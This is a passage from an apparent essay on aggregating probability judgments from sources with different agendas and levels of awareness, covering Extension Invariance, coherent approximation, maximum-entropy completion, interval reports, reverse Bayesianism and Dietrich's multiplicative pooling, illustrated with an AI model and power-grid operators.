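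There are two better reasons to prefer {A, B}. First, it is the only pair among A, B and C that both sources regard as independent. Second, the lines may fail for separate physical reasons, while being matched does not cause anything. But both reasons require a good deal of knowledge. To check for independence, we need each source's probabilities for the combinations of events, and neither the operators nor the model had any for O and R in the original grid example. To judge what causes what, we have to know what the events are, and all anyone knows about R is that the model distinguishes it from other states.

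For a model, one might try to replace the atomic sentences of a language with internal features, such as directions in its activations that respond to particular conditions. If one feature tracked A, another tracked C, and none tracked B alone, the model's premises would arguably be {A, C}, and multiplying would give 0.09, whereas the operators' premises give 0.25. Whether such features are the right units is a separate question.

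Dietrich and List's argument from influence suggests an experiment that is easier to do on a model than on a person. If changing the model's internal state associated with the main line also changes its probability for an outage, but changing the state associated with an outage does not change its probability for the main line, then the main line is a premise in the required sense. This would show the order in which the model computes things, which may differ from the order of causes in the grid.

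Even a well-established internal feature could serve as a premise only if the other sources also had probabilities for it. Independence on premises makes the pooled probability of R a function of the sources' probabilities for R. The model's probability for R is 0.6, but the operators have no name for the state and have not given a probability for it.

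## Pooling when a source gives no probability for some events

The grid operators have no probability for R, and the model has none for O. Such gaps are unavoidable. *Probable Probabilities* notes that 300 simple propositions have about 10⁹⁰ logically independent probabilities for their conjunctions, while recent estimates put the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵. Every source therefore lacks probabilities for almost all events, so a pooling rule must specify how to handle missing ones.

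Pettigrew tests several such policies. They suit sources that are silent on an event, but can go wrong with sources that are unaware of it. Most of his tests use the three outcomes from the earlier example, labelled X, Y and Z here, exactly one of which must occur.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Source 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | none |

### Unstated commitments

As before, averaging the available credences gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which is incoherent because they sum to 1.15. The obvious repair is to divide each by that sum, which gives 0.130, 0.435 and 0.435. Geometric pooling already includes rescaling, and it gives 0.125, 0.433 and 0.442 when applied to the available credences.

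Both results are coherent, but they ignore the probability for Z implied by source 2's other credences. Its credences in X and Y sum to 0.8, so it must give Z 0.2 to be coherent. If source 2 had reported that 0.2, the linear pool would have been (0.15, 0.5, 0.35) and the geometric pool (0.149, 0.517, 0.334). The repaired averages give Z a much higher probability because they use only source 1's probability for Z.

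Rescaling is sometimes impossible. Suppose one source gives only "X or Y" a probability of 0.2, and another gives only "Y or Z" a probability of 0.3. The two events together cover every outcome, so their probabilities must sum to at least 1, but these sum to 0.5. Rescaling requires a pooled probability for each outcome, and neither source gave a probability for any single outcome.

Pettigrew proposes a principle, Extension Invariance, that excludes the repaired averages. If each source's credences have exactly one extension to the union of all the sources' agendas, then pooling the original credences must give the same result as pooling the extensions. He reasons that if your stated credences commit you to a further one, stating it as well should not change the pool.

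One might object that people who came to consider a further event would often change their other credences too. The forecaster who had never thought of mist might lower her credences in rain and sun once she considered it. Similarly, a climate scientist might have a credence only in a sea-level rise of at least 60 cm, perhaps because only specialists in sea-level modelling have credences in the finer bands. If she had those credences, she would be a specialist with different evidence, and she might give the 60 cm rise a different probability.

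Pettigrew replies that the principle concerns what the sources' actual credences commit them to, not what anyone would believe in other circumstances, and that a pool of actual opinions should include those commitments. This is a good answer for the climate scientist but a weaker one for the forecaster, whose "commitment" to probability 0 for mist exists only because we treat rain and sun as the full list of possibilities.

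### The coherent approximation principle

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi posed the general problem in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). Their experts judge simple and complex events, which may differ from one expert to the next, and the judgments taken together are probably incoherent. Their solution, the coherent approximation principle, takes as the pool the coherent set of credences with the smallest total squared difference from all the reported credences.

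In the example, we need x, y and z that sum to 1 and minimize

(x − 0.1)² + (x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.4)² + (y − 0.6)² + (z − 0.5)².

1. If the three numbers did not have to sum to 1, the best values would be the averages 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5. These are too high by 0.15 in total.
2. Two reported credences hold x in place and two hold y, but only one holds z. At the minimum, z therefore moves twice as far as x or y.
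3. The reductions are d, d and 2d, and they sum to 0.15, so d is 0.0375. The pool is (0.1125, 0.4625, 0.425).

Now suppose source 2 also reports its implied 0.2 for Z. Each outcome then has two credences, and their averages, (0.15, 0.5, 0.35), already sum to 1, so they are the pool. The pooled probability of Z has fallen from 0.425 to 0.35, although source 2 added only a credence that its others already implied. The principle therefore violates Extension Invariance.

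The principle handles the case that rescaling could not, by adding 0.25 to each credence, which gives 0.45 and 0.55. It also accepts incoherent sources, which is useful because people are rarely coherent. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about simple and complex weather events, and none gave coherent answers.

If coherent sources judge the same events, the principle gives the equal-weight linear pool. Other measures of distance give other rules. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, prove that there is a single nearest coherent set of credences for a wide class of distances, provided some coherent set is at a finite distance. One of these distances is binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much extra surprise a source should expect if its credence differs from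 the true probability. When several sources judge a single event, minimizing this divergence gives the log-odds pool.

Extension Invariance still fails if we change the weights or the distance. If we count source 1's credence in Z twice to make up for the missing one, the pool is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). In an earlier post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew tried dividing each source's total by the number of events on its agenda, so that sources with longer agendas would not dominate. Here that gives (0.12, 0.48, 0.40), which is closer to the linear pool but still differs from it.

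Pettigrew then proves that every version of the principle with a differentiable distance violates Extension Invariance. The simplest case has two outcomes. Suppose the operators report 0.3 for an outage and 0.7 for no outage, while another forecaster gives a probability only for an outage, 0.6. The pooled probability p of an outage minimizes 2(p − 0.3)² + (p − 0.6)², so it is 0.4. If the forecaster adds that no outage has probability 0.4, the pool rises to 0.45. The extra report would make no difference only if the forecaster's credence in an outage were 0.4, because only then would 0.4 be the best fit to that report alone. Requiring every agenda to contain negations removes this case, but it leaves the result for X, Y and Z unchanged.

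Whether the violation is a fault depends on where the extra number comes from. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, note that the principle finds the most likely true probabilities if each report is a true value plus independent random noise. On that model, a report on Z is another measurement and should change the pooled probabilities. Hess and Levine prove a similar result, using a different distance measure, for sources that each report how often an event occurred in a separate series of trials. But if source 2 got its 0.2 by subtracting 0.8 from 1, the number adds no information. Separate noisy estimates would seldom sum to exactly 1, so Pettigrew's assumption is usually more realistic for coherent sources.

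### Whether Extension Invariance improves accuracy

If the reported credences are incoherent together, the coherent approximation principle replaces them with the nearest coherent ones. This always lowers their Brier score, whichever events occur. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and the truth, where a true event counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Hess and Levine present a more general theorem, by Predd and others, that covers every proper scoring rule, meaning any penalty that a person expects to minimize by reporting her real credence.

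This guarantee seems to favour the principle over Extension Invariance. If Z is true, the five reported credences have a total Brier score of 0.82. Replacing them with the coherent approximation lowers the total to 0.784, while replacing them with (0.15, 0.5, 0.35) raises it to 0.968. But this total includes source 1's credence in Z and leaves out the credence of 0.2 in Z that source 2's reported credences imply. If we include it, the original total is 1.46, and the pool (0.15, 0.5, 0.35) lowers it to 1.39. The guarantee therefore depends on which credences we count, and the two sides disagree about that.

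Pettigrew's own argument considers everything that the two sources might have reported. Each is committed to a credence in Z, 0.5 for source 1 and 0.2 for source 2, and each may or may not state it. The coherent approximation varies accordingly:

| Who reports a credence in Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Only source 1 | 0.1125 | 0.4625 | 0.425 |
| Only source 2 | 0.1875 | 0.5375 | 0.275 |
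| Both | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The average of the four rows is (0.15, 0.5, 0.35), which is the linear pool of the completed credences. With squared errors, the average of several different forecasts always scores better than those forecasts do on average. So if the four rows are equally likely, always using the linear pool of the completed credences gives a better expected Brier score than using coherent approximation, whichever outcome occurs. Pettigrew proves that the same holds for any two sources whose missing credences follow from the ones they report.

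The gain is small, about 0.004 in this example, while the linear pool's own score is 0.395 if Y occurs and higher otherwise. The argument also assumes that what a source believes is unrelated to whether it reports on Z. This assumption looks doubtful in the case from Pettigrew's reply to the counterfactual objection, where only specialists had credences in the finer bands of sea-level rise. If the sources that report on Z tend to know more about it, the extra weight that coherent approximation gives them could make the pool more accurate.

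### Tests on real forecasts

Predd and colleagues tested the principle on five existing sets of forecasts. Each judge had estimated the probabilities of 34 randomly selected events. Ten were simple, such as a stock's performance, and 24 combined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not". The table gives the average Brier score per event. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

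| Subject | Judges | Original forecasts | Each judge made coherent | Average for each event | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

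Coherent approximation has the best score in every row, but the theorem about Brier scores guarantees that it will beat the original forecasts. The theorem also guarantees that it will beat the averages, because the method amounts to averaging the forecasts for each event and then moving those averages towards coherence. Only the size of the improvement is an empirical finding. On stocks, the pool is barely better than answering 0.5 every time.

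A second measure, slope, has no such guarantee. It is the average probability that the judges gave to events that happened, minus the average for events that did not. Coherent approximation raised the slope of the original forecasts in four sets and left it unchanged in the fifth. But making each judge coherent separately gave a higher slope than pooling in every set except stocks. By this measure, most of the benefit came from correcting each judge's own inconsistencies.

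Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large panel. So Predd and colleagues enforced coherence only within small groups of events, such as a conjunction and its two parts, and cycled through the groups until the probabilities converged. This took about 10 seconds for the 1,598 stock forecasts, whereas Osherson and Vardi's earlier method had taken hours.

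*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) later applied the principle on a much larger scale. It used nearly half a million probability estimates for events related to the 2008 US presidential election, with about 16,000 judges giving roughly 30 estimates each. Giving more weight to judges who seemed more credible made the pool significantly more accurate than the unweighted version and took about as long to compute. Using the same data, *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* reports that accuracy also improved when the method held some constraints fixed or corrected for psychological bias.

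One can also treat a judge's coherence as a sign of credibility. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009) recommends giving more coherent judges larger weights, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* develops this idea for forecasts of a single yes-or-no event. But incoherence can only appear among several related credences. The grid model gives only one, 0.6 for R, which is coherent whether or not the model is reliable.

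These tests do not settle the dispute over Extension Invariance, because they compare coherent approximation only with the original forecasts, simple averages or other versions of itself. In the five smaller sets, the researchers also assigned every judge the same number of randomly chosen events, so a judge's silence about an event revealed nothing about what she knew. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) promotes a similar method because it lets judges choose which events to assess, in which case their silence may well be informative.

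### Pooling sets of extensions

Extension Invariance covers only sources whose missing credences follow from the ones they report, and often they don't. Suppose one source reports only a probability of 0.8 for X, and another reports only 0.8 for Y. The first could divide the remaining 0.2 between Y and Z in any proportion, and the second could do the same with X and Z.

We could represent each source by the set of all its extensions and find the credences with the smallest total distance to these sets. Pettigrew adapts this method from work by Martin Adamčík and George Wilmers. The method satisfies Extension Invariance because a source with only one extension has the same set whether or not it states the implied credences. But we can define the distance from a point to a set in more than one way.

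| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest extension | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the farthest extension | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Linear pool of extensions with the highest entropy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Highest-entropy extension of each source, then linear pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Pettigrew finds the first two results too extreme. Measuring to the nearest extension gives the same pool as if both sources had ruled out Z. Measuring to the farthest gives the same pool as if each had ruled out the outcome the other reported on, though neither source has ruled out these outcomes.

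Pettigrew's 2017 post used the average of the two distances. In this case that gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the same as filling in each source's missing credences by that rule and then averaging. Pettigrew conjectured that the two procedures always agree, but they differ in another of his examples. One source gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the other reports only a credence of 0.5 in X. Filling in the second source's credences gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and averaging then gives (0.4, 0.425, 0.175). The post gives the same result for minimizing the total distance, but the minimum is at about (0.4, 0.383, 0.217).

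The sets don't overlap here, because X and Y are mutually exclusive and can't both have probability 0.8. If they did overlap, intersecting them would be simpler still, since any credences in the intersection would agree with everything the sources reported.

### Filling gaps with maximum entropy

Pettigrew's eventual proposal completes each source's credences separately and then pools them by whatever rule we prefer for a common agenda. To complete a source's credences, we choose the extension with the highest Shannon entropy,

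H(P) = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω),

where the sum runs over all worlds ω. Entropy is highest when every world has the same probability and lowest when one world has all of it, so Pettigrew uses it to measure how unopinionated a set of credences is. The source that gives X 0.8 becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the other becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and their linear pool is the last row of the table. Choosing the highest entropy after pooling instead gives the row above it, because the entropy of the pool is higher when Z gets as much probability as possible.

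Pettigrew's argument for this rule concerns groups that we treat as agents, such as scientists writing a paper together or a company on trial. The paper's lead author has a duty not to attribute opinions to her colleagues beyond what filling the gap requires, and a duty to readers not to go beyond what the scientists have concluded. Courts judge conduct by the standard of a "reasonable person", whom American judges have described as prudent and cautious. Pettigrew concludes that we should fill gaps as conservatively as possible in both settings. He thinks the rule may also suit pools that only summarize opinions, but leaves that case open.

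The argument is persuasive against inventing strong opinions for people, but it is less clear that maximum entropy avoids doing this. Someone who knows that outages are rare would not regard 0.5 as a cautious probability of an outage. Pettigrew partly allows for this by requiring the extension to respect the source's evidence as well as its credences. If the model's data showed that outages happen on 2% of days and contained nothing else relevant to tomorrow, one could fill in 0.02. But that requires knowing what the model's evidence implies about outages, which one can't learn from its report on R.

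### The rules on the grid example

The operators give O a probability of 0.3, and the model gives R a probability of 0.6. These probabilities are jointly coherent, so the coherent approximation principle leaves them unchanged. O stays at 0.3, below the threshold of 0.35, so the operators take no precautions. The same would happen if the model gave R 0.01 or 0.99. Whenever the combined reports are coherent and only one source gives a probability for an event, that probability becomes the pooled probability, however much weight the other sources have.

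Maximum entropy has the opposite effect. Given only that R has probability 0.6, the highest-entropy extension divides that 0.6 equally between outage and no outage, and does the same with the remaining 0.4. This gives the model a credence of 0.5 in O. The linear pool for O is then ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.40, so the operators take precautions. Again, the model's credence in R makes no difference. Adding more sources that give no probability for O would move the pool closer to 0.5, and with nine of them it would be 0.48.

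The filled-in value also depends on which other events are on the agenda. Suppose the operators also report a probability for a severe outage. The possibilities are now a severe outage, a milder outage and no outage, rather than just outage and no outage. Maximum entropy completes the model's credences by giving each of the three 1/3, so O gets 2/3 and the pool rises to 0.483. The pool rises to this value whatever probability the operators give to a severe outage, even though nobody's view of O has changed.

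If the operators instead divide "no outage" into normal running and reserve power, the model's filled-in credence in O falls to 1/3. The pooled probability is then 0.317, and they take no precautions.

| Rule | Pooled probability of O | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent approximation | 0.30 | no |
| Maximum entropy, O and R only | 0.40 | yes |
| Maximum entropy, with severe outage added | 0.483 | yes |
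| Maximum entropy, with normal and reserve running added | 0.317 | no |
| All extensions | 0.15 to 0.65 | undecided |

Fox and Clemen found the same partition dependence in human judgments, but here it is built into the rule. Linear pooling again doesn't prevent it, because changing the agenda changes the probabilities we attribute to the model. An agenda setter who wants precautions could get them by asking the operators one more question about outages.

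The distance-based rules do no better. Using the distance to the nearest extension leaves O at 0.30. Using the distance to the farthest gives both O and R 0.5 whatever credences the sources report, because 0.5 is the safest choice against an unknown credence that could be 0 or 1. Using the average of the two distances also gives 0.5 for both events. Filling in the missing credences by the same rule and then averaging gives 0.40 for O and 0.55 for R, so Pettigrew's conjecture fails here too.

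### When to report an interval

We could also keep all the extensions and pool every combination. On the grid, this gives the range already found for O, from 0.15 to 0.65. Ivanovska and Slavkovik represent abstention in a way that is compatible with this approach. Their framework lets a source report lower bounds on probabilities, and a source that abstains on an event reports only that its probability is at least 0.

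Adding severe outages to the agenda does not change this interval, and neither does having a source state its implied credences, so the interval satisfies Extension Invariance. If the sources that give no probability for the event have reported nothing else that restricts it, the interval's width equals their combined weight. In a panel of ten equally weighted sources, one such source would produce an interval only 0.1 wide, which the panel could usually ignore.

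Even a wide interval may settle a decision if the events are logically connected. If R guaranteed an outage, the model's minimum of 0.6 for O would put the pool between 0.45 and 0.65, and the operators would take precautions without needing to know more. If R excluded an outage, the pool would lie between 0.15 and 0.35, which is never above the threshold, so they would take no precautions.

An interval is therefore the better output when the threshold lies outside it, when several users with different thresholds will read the same report, or when somebody can still obtain the missing probability. In the last case, readers given a single number such as 0.40 could not tell that anything was missing. With more than one event, the panel has to keep the whole set of pools, not just a separate interval for each event. In the case with 0.8 for X and 0.8 for Y, the pooled probabilities of X and Y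 each run from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of Z from 0 to 0.2, but most combinations of values from these intervals do not sum to 1.

In the grid example, the threshold of 0.35 lies inside the interval, so the operators need a further rule. That threshold could arise, for example, if an outage would cost 100 and precautions that prevent the whole loss cost 35. Under a cautious rule, the operators act on the highest probability in the interval, 0.65, and so take precautions. But when a source that gives no probability has half the weight, the upper end of the interval is never below 0.5, so the operators would take precautions every day, even if they were certain that there would be no outage.

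A less extreme rule is to choose the action whose largest possible mistake is smaller. If the pool should have been 0.15, the expected loss without precautions was only 15, so taking them wastes 20. If it should have been 0.65, the expected loss was 65, so doing without them wastes 30. The rule therefore favours precautions. In general, it leads to the same decision as using the midpoint of the interval as the probability. Here the midpoint is 0.40, the same as the maximum-entropy pool on O and R alone. The midpoint has the advantage of staying at 0.40 when severe outages are added to the agenda. Its justification also depends only on the costs, not on any claim about what the model believes.

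Intervals can also get wider as the operators learn more. If they learn that the grid is in state R, the interval for O grows from 0.15–0.65 to 0–1, because nobody has given a probability for an outage in that state, and the reports are compatible with R always causing an outage and with R never causing one. The interval grows by the same amount if they learn that the grid is not in state R. Statisticians call this dilation. Filling in a single number would avoid it, but only by assuming what the operators most need to know, which is how probable an outage is when the grid is in state R and when it is not.

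## Possibilities and evidence that one source cannot express

The rules for filling gaps assume that the source could have reported the missing probability, but an unaware source has none to report. It may be unable to conceive of some possibilities that the pool covers, such as mist, or it may conceive of all of them but not of another source's evidence about them. Missing evidence is much easier to deal with than missing possibilities.

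Bets can show whether someone is unaware of an event or gives it probability 0. A forecaster who gives mist probability 0 is certain that there will be no mist, and would bet everything she owns on it. A forecaster who has never thought of mist has no reason to make that bet, because she hasn't thought of "no mist" either. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes a test based on this symmetry, in which people are unaware of an event if and only if they act as if both the event and its negation had probability 0. Coherent credences cannot assign 0 to both, so recording the unaware forecaster's attitude as a 0, as Extension Invariance requires, misrepresents it.

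### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose that a forecaster gives 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to sun, then hears about mist and gives it 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive from axioms about choice, requires her to keep the ratio between rain and sun. She must therefore give them 0.4 each. In general, if P is her old probability function and P⁺ her new one, then

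P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B)

for any two of the old worlds A and B that had positive probability. Ordinary conditioning removes worlds and keeps the ratios among those that remain, so learning that there will be no mist would take her back to 0.5 and 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism adds worlds and keeps the same ratios.

The main axiom is that discovering mist should not change the forecaster's preference between two options that have the same outcome whenever there is mist. Another axiom is that her attitude to known risks stays the same as her awareness grows. Schipper reports that a 2017 experiment could not reject the second axiom, but the experiment only made people aware of extra outcomes in lotteries.

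The rule also covers discoveries that split old possibilities instead of adding new ones. In an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley, someone gives 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather and then realizes that it could also be humid or not humid. She should keep the 0.2 and divide it between the two cases. Similarly, if the grid operators became aware of R, they would keep their 0.3 for an outage and divide it between outages in state R and outages outside it. The rule doesn't determine the split, so it doesn't supply the linking probabilities they need.

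### Counterexamples and replies

Mahtani (2020) gives two examples in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that have the same structure but seem to require different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the landlord singing and 0.5 to Bob singing. You also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing", because Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have to stay equally probable, the other tenant must get probability 0, however plausible he is.

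Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* avoids this result by restricting the rule. As Mahtani presents the restriction, the probabilities of two propositions must keep their ratio only if both propositions exclude the new possibility, or if learning that the new possibility is true would not change the ratio. The landlord and Bob both exclude the other tenant, so their probabilities stay equal, while the probability of "a tenant" can rise. You could then give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

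In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to a lion, because you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads must fall to 0.4. This is absurd because the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the 0.2 should come entirely from the lion.

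The propositions are related in the same way in both examples, so no restriction based only on those relations can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that we have to consider the attitudes people are disposed to have toward propositions they are not yet aware of. You were already disposed to give heads a probability of 0.5 whatever was on the other side of the coin, but you had no similar commitment about the landlord.

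Refinements can also change the ratios between old probabilities. Suppose the operators think the north and east lines are equally likely to fail, and then hear for the first time about solar storms, which are more dangerous to the longer north line. Each old possibility splits into a version with a storm and one without, but the operators should now think the north line is more likely to fail than the east line. Steele and Stefánsson argue more generally that becoming aware of something changes how a person understands the relations among old propositions. They see no clear boundary between the credences that the discovery affects and those it doesn't, so they deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality.

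Defenders of the rule have replied by describing awareness growth differently. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates it into two stages, revising what one is aware of and then extending one's beliefs. He argues that Mahtani's examples show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state any rule for the second. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement and defends the use of catch-all propositions. A forecaster with a catch-all might start with 0.4 for rain, 0.4 for sun and 0.2 for "something else". Learning that mist is possible then only divides the 0.2, so ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment. But the forecaster has to give a probability to possibilities she can't describe, which an unaware source may never have done.

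Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the original theory to people who expect to make discoveries they cannot yet imagine, and who have beliefs about how likely this is. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. In a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality strictly constrains how people can expect to respond to awareness growth that they anticipate. Operators who know that their model has concepts they lack anticipate such growth.

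Schipper (2025) shows that even a small doubt about the old probabilities can make someone appear to break the rule. Suppose you are 90% confident in a prior that gives some event 1/2, and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. You use the prior you are most confident in, so you start with 1/2. Then you become aware of a distinction that splits both the event and its negation. The first prior has many extensions that keep its ratios. If your 90% is spread evenly over ten of them, each gets 9%, while a single extension of the other prior keeps its 10%, so you switch to 2/3. The switch depends on using one prior and ignoring the rest. Averaging over the priors would give about 0.517 both before and after.

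### Who sets the probability of the new possibility

Even where the rule is right, it fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probabilities of new events. They compare this to ordinary Bayesianism, which does not specify a starting prior. In a pool, however, the probabilities of new events may come from a different source than the ratios.

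Suppose that two forecasters have equal weight. Forecaster A is unaware of mist and gives 0.5 each to rain and sun. Forecaster B gives 0.2 to rain, 0.4 to sun and 0.4 to mist.

| How A's missing probability for mist is handled | Rain | Sun | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0, linear pool | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Set to 0, geometric pool | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Copied from B, old ratio kept, linear pool | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
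| A hears about mist and gives it 0.1, old ratio kept, linear pool | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.25 |

Setting A's probability of mist to 0 treats A's ignorance as evidence against mist. Copying B's probability avoids this but lets B alone determine the pooled probability of mist. With nine forecasters like A and one like B, that probability would still be 0.4, so anyone could dominate a panel by thinking of a possibility nobody else had considered.

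Explaining mist to A and asking for her probability is better than either. She may already have relevant evidence without having thought of it as evidence about mist. For example, if she has forecast the weather in the same valley for thirty years and never encountered mist, it is probably rare there. If nobody can explain mist to A, the pool can still report an interval for its probability, here from 0.2 to 0.7.

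### State spaces of different richness

Economists often model unawareness with several state spaces. In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's approach, some spaces describe the world in more detail than others, and a projection maps each state in a more detailed space to the state in a less detailed one that leaves out the extra detail. For the grid, one space would distinguish only outage from no outage, another only R from not R, and a more detailed one would have all four combinations. The operators' probabilities apply to the first space and the model's to the second. Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) gives a similar example in which a firm's owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware only of the innovation.

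Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, puts all the partial descriptions in one space, ordered by how specific they are. Roughly, someone is aware of an event if she can take any possibility she conceives of and make it more specific in either direction, so that the event is true or false. The older approach counts someone as unaware of something if she neither knows it nor knows that she doesn't know it. Holliday objects that an investor who wrongly believes he knows a firm is profitable would then count as unaware of its profitability.

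His model also allows someone to be aware of a compound event but not of its parts. A machine could be in this position if it detected whether two power lines matched without representing the state of either one. But neither framework supplies the linking probabilities.

### Pooling evidence that nobody can share

Sources may all conceive of the same possibilities but not of one another's evidence. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) gives the example of a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face. The other jurors don't know what a suspicious smile would look like, so they have no credence in the event she observed, although all the jurors have credences in the defendant's guilt.

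Dietrich assumes a partition of the worlds into hypotheses, such as guilty and not guilty, to each of which every source gives positive probability. Source i has a prior opinion pᵢ, which gives its probabilities for the hypotheses based only on information that all the sources share. It then observes some private evidence Eᵢ and has a posterior opinion πᵢ. It needs credences only in the hypotheses and its own evidence. The group has a prior p and a posterior π of its own, and its probability function P covers everyone's evidence, even if no member could understand all of it. There are four assumptions:

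- Each source updates by conditioning, so πᵢ(H) = Pᵢ(H | Eᵢ), where Pᵢ is its prior probability function.
- The group conditions on everyone's evidence, so π(H) = P(H | E₁ and … and Eₙ).
- The group accepts each source's own judgment of how probable its evidence is under each hypothesis, so P(Eᵢ | H) = Pᵢ(Eᵢ | H).
- Given any hypothesis, the items of evidence E₁ to Eₙ are probabilistically independent.

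If all the sources and the group share the same prior p, the pool follows in four steps. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal after rescaling.

1. By Bayes' theorem, π(H) ∝ p(H) × P(E₁ and … and Eₙ | H).
2. Independence turns this into p(H) × P(E₁ | H) × … × P(Eₙ | H).
3. By the third assumption and Bayes' theorem, each P(Eᵢ | H) equals πᵢ(H) × Pᵢ(Eᵢ) / p(H).
4. Pᵢ(Eᵢ) is the same for every hypothesis, so rescaling removes it. This leaves

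π(H) ∝ π₁(H) × … × πₙ(H) / p(H)ⁿ⁻¹.

The evidence no longer appears in the formula. Only its relative probability under each hypothesis matters, and we can calculate that from the change between each source's prior and posterior. If the smile is twice as probable when the defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent, seeing it doubles the juror's odds of guilt. The other jurors can use this doubling without knowing what caused it.

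The formula is the multiplicative rule used in earlier sections, and its results depend heavily on the prior. Suppose that two sources each give a hypothesis 0.7:

| Shared prior | Multiplicative pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.956 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.377 | 0.7 |

With a prior of 0.5, for example, the formula gives 0.49/0.5 = 0.98 for the hypothesis and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for its negation, so the pooled probability is 0.98/1.16 ≈ 0.845. Each source's evidence favours the hypothesis, so their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone. With a prior of 0.9, each source's evidence counts against the hypothesis. With a prior of 0.7, neither source's evidence has moved its probability, so there is no reason for the pool to differ from 0.7. A linear pool returns 0.7 in all three cases because it doesn't use the prior.

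### Applying the formula to a model and its operators

In the original grid example, both sources would first need probabilities for an outage. Getting such a shared set of hypotheses from a model is a translation problem. The model can then treat R as evidence about outages even if the operators never learn what R is.

Suppose outages happen on 10% of days, both sources start from this rate, and the operators now give an outage 0.3 while the model gives it 0.2. The linear pool is 0.25, below the operators' threshold of 0.35. The multiplicative pool is 0.49, so the operators take precautions even though neither source alone would have justified them. If the shared prior were 0.2, the model's evidence would not have changed its probability, and the multiplicative pool would be 0.3. The operators take precautions only if the prior is below about 0.17, so they need to know it accurately.

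To find a person's prior, one asks what she would have thought without her private evidence. One can rerun a model without today's sensor data, but this does not remove any private evidence it learned from training data the operators have never seen. The prior should still include information that both sources share. Suppose both give an outage a probability of 0.7 only because the same weather forecast predicts a heatwave. The right prior is then 0.7, and so is the pooled probability. Using the year-round outage rate of, say, 0.2 as the prior would give a pooled probability of 0.956, because the heatwave would count twice.

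The prior is harder to define if the source had no concept of its evidence before observing it. Dietrich allows a source to extend its credences to a new event while observing it. The formula works only if this extension does not change the source's opinion about the hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism requires for refinements. The solar storm example shows that the extension sometimes should change that opinion. In such cases, part of the change from prior to posterior comes from the new concept, but the formula treats the whole change as evidence.

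Independence is also a strong assumption. If ten sources each give 0.7 and the prior is 0.5, pooling them as independent gives 0.9998. That may be right for ten separate investigations, but not for ten copies of a model that read the same sensor. Different sensors can also be dependent if the same damp affects them whether or not there is an outage.

The operators must also trust the model's interpretation of its own evidence. If the model is overconfident and its evidence supports only 0.12 instead of 0.2, the pool should have been about 0.34 and the operators should not have taken precautions. Linear pooling can give an unreliable source less weight, but this formula has no weights. Dietrich accepts each source's interpretation because nobody else may be able to understand the evidence. That is why the operators can't check the model's interpretation of R directly, but the interpretation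 could still be wrong. They could compare the model's past forecasts with actual outages and correct its probabilities before pooling.

### Different priors and overlapping evidence

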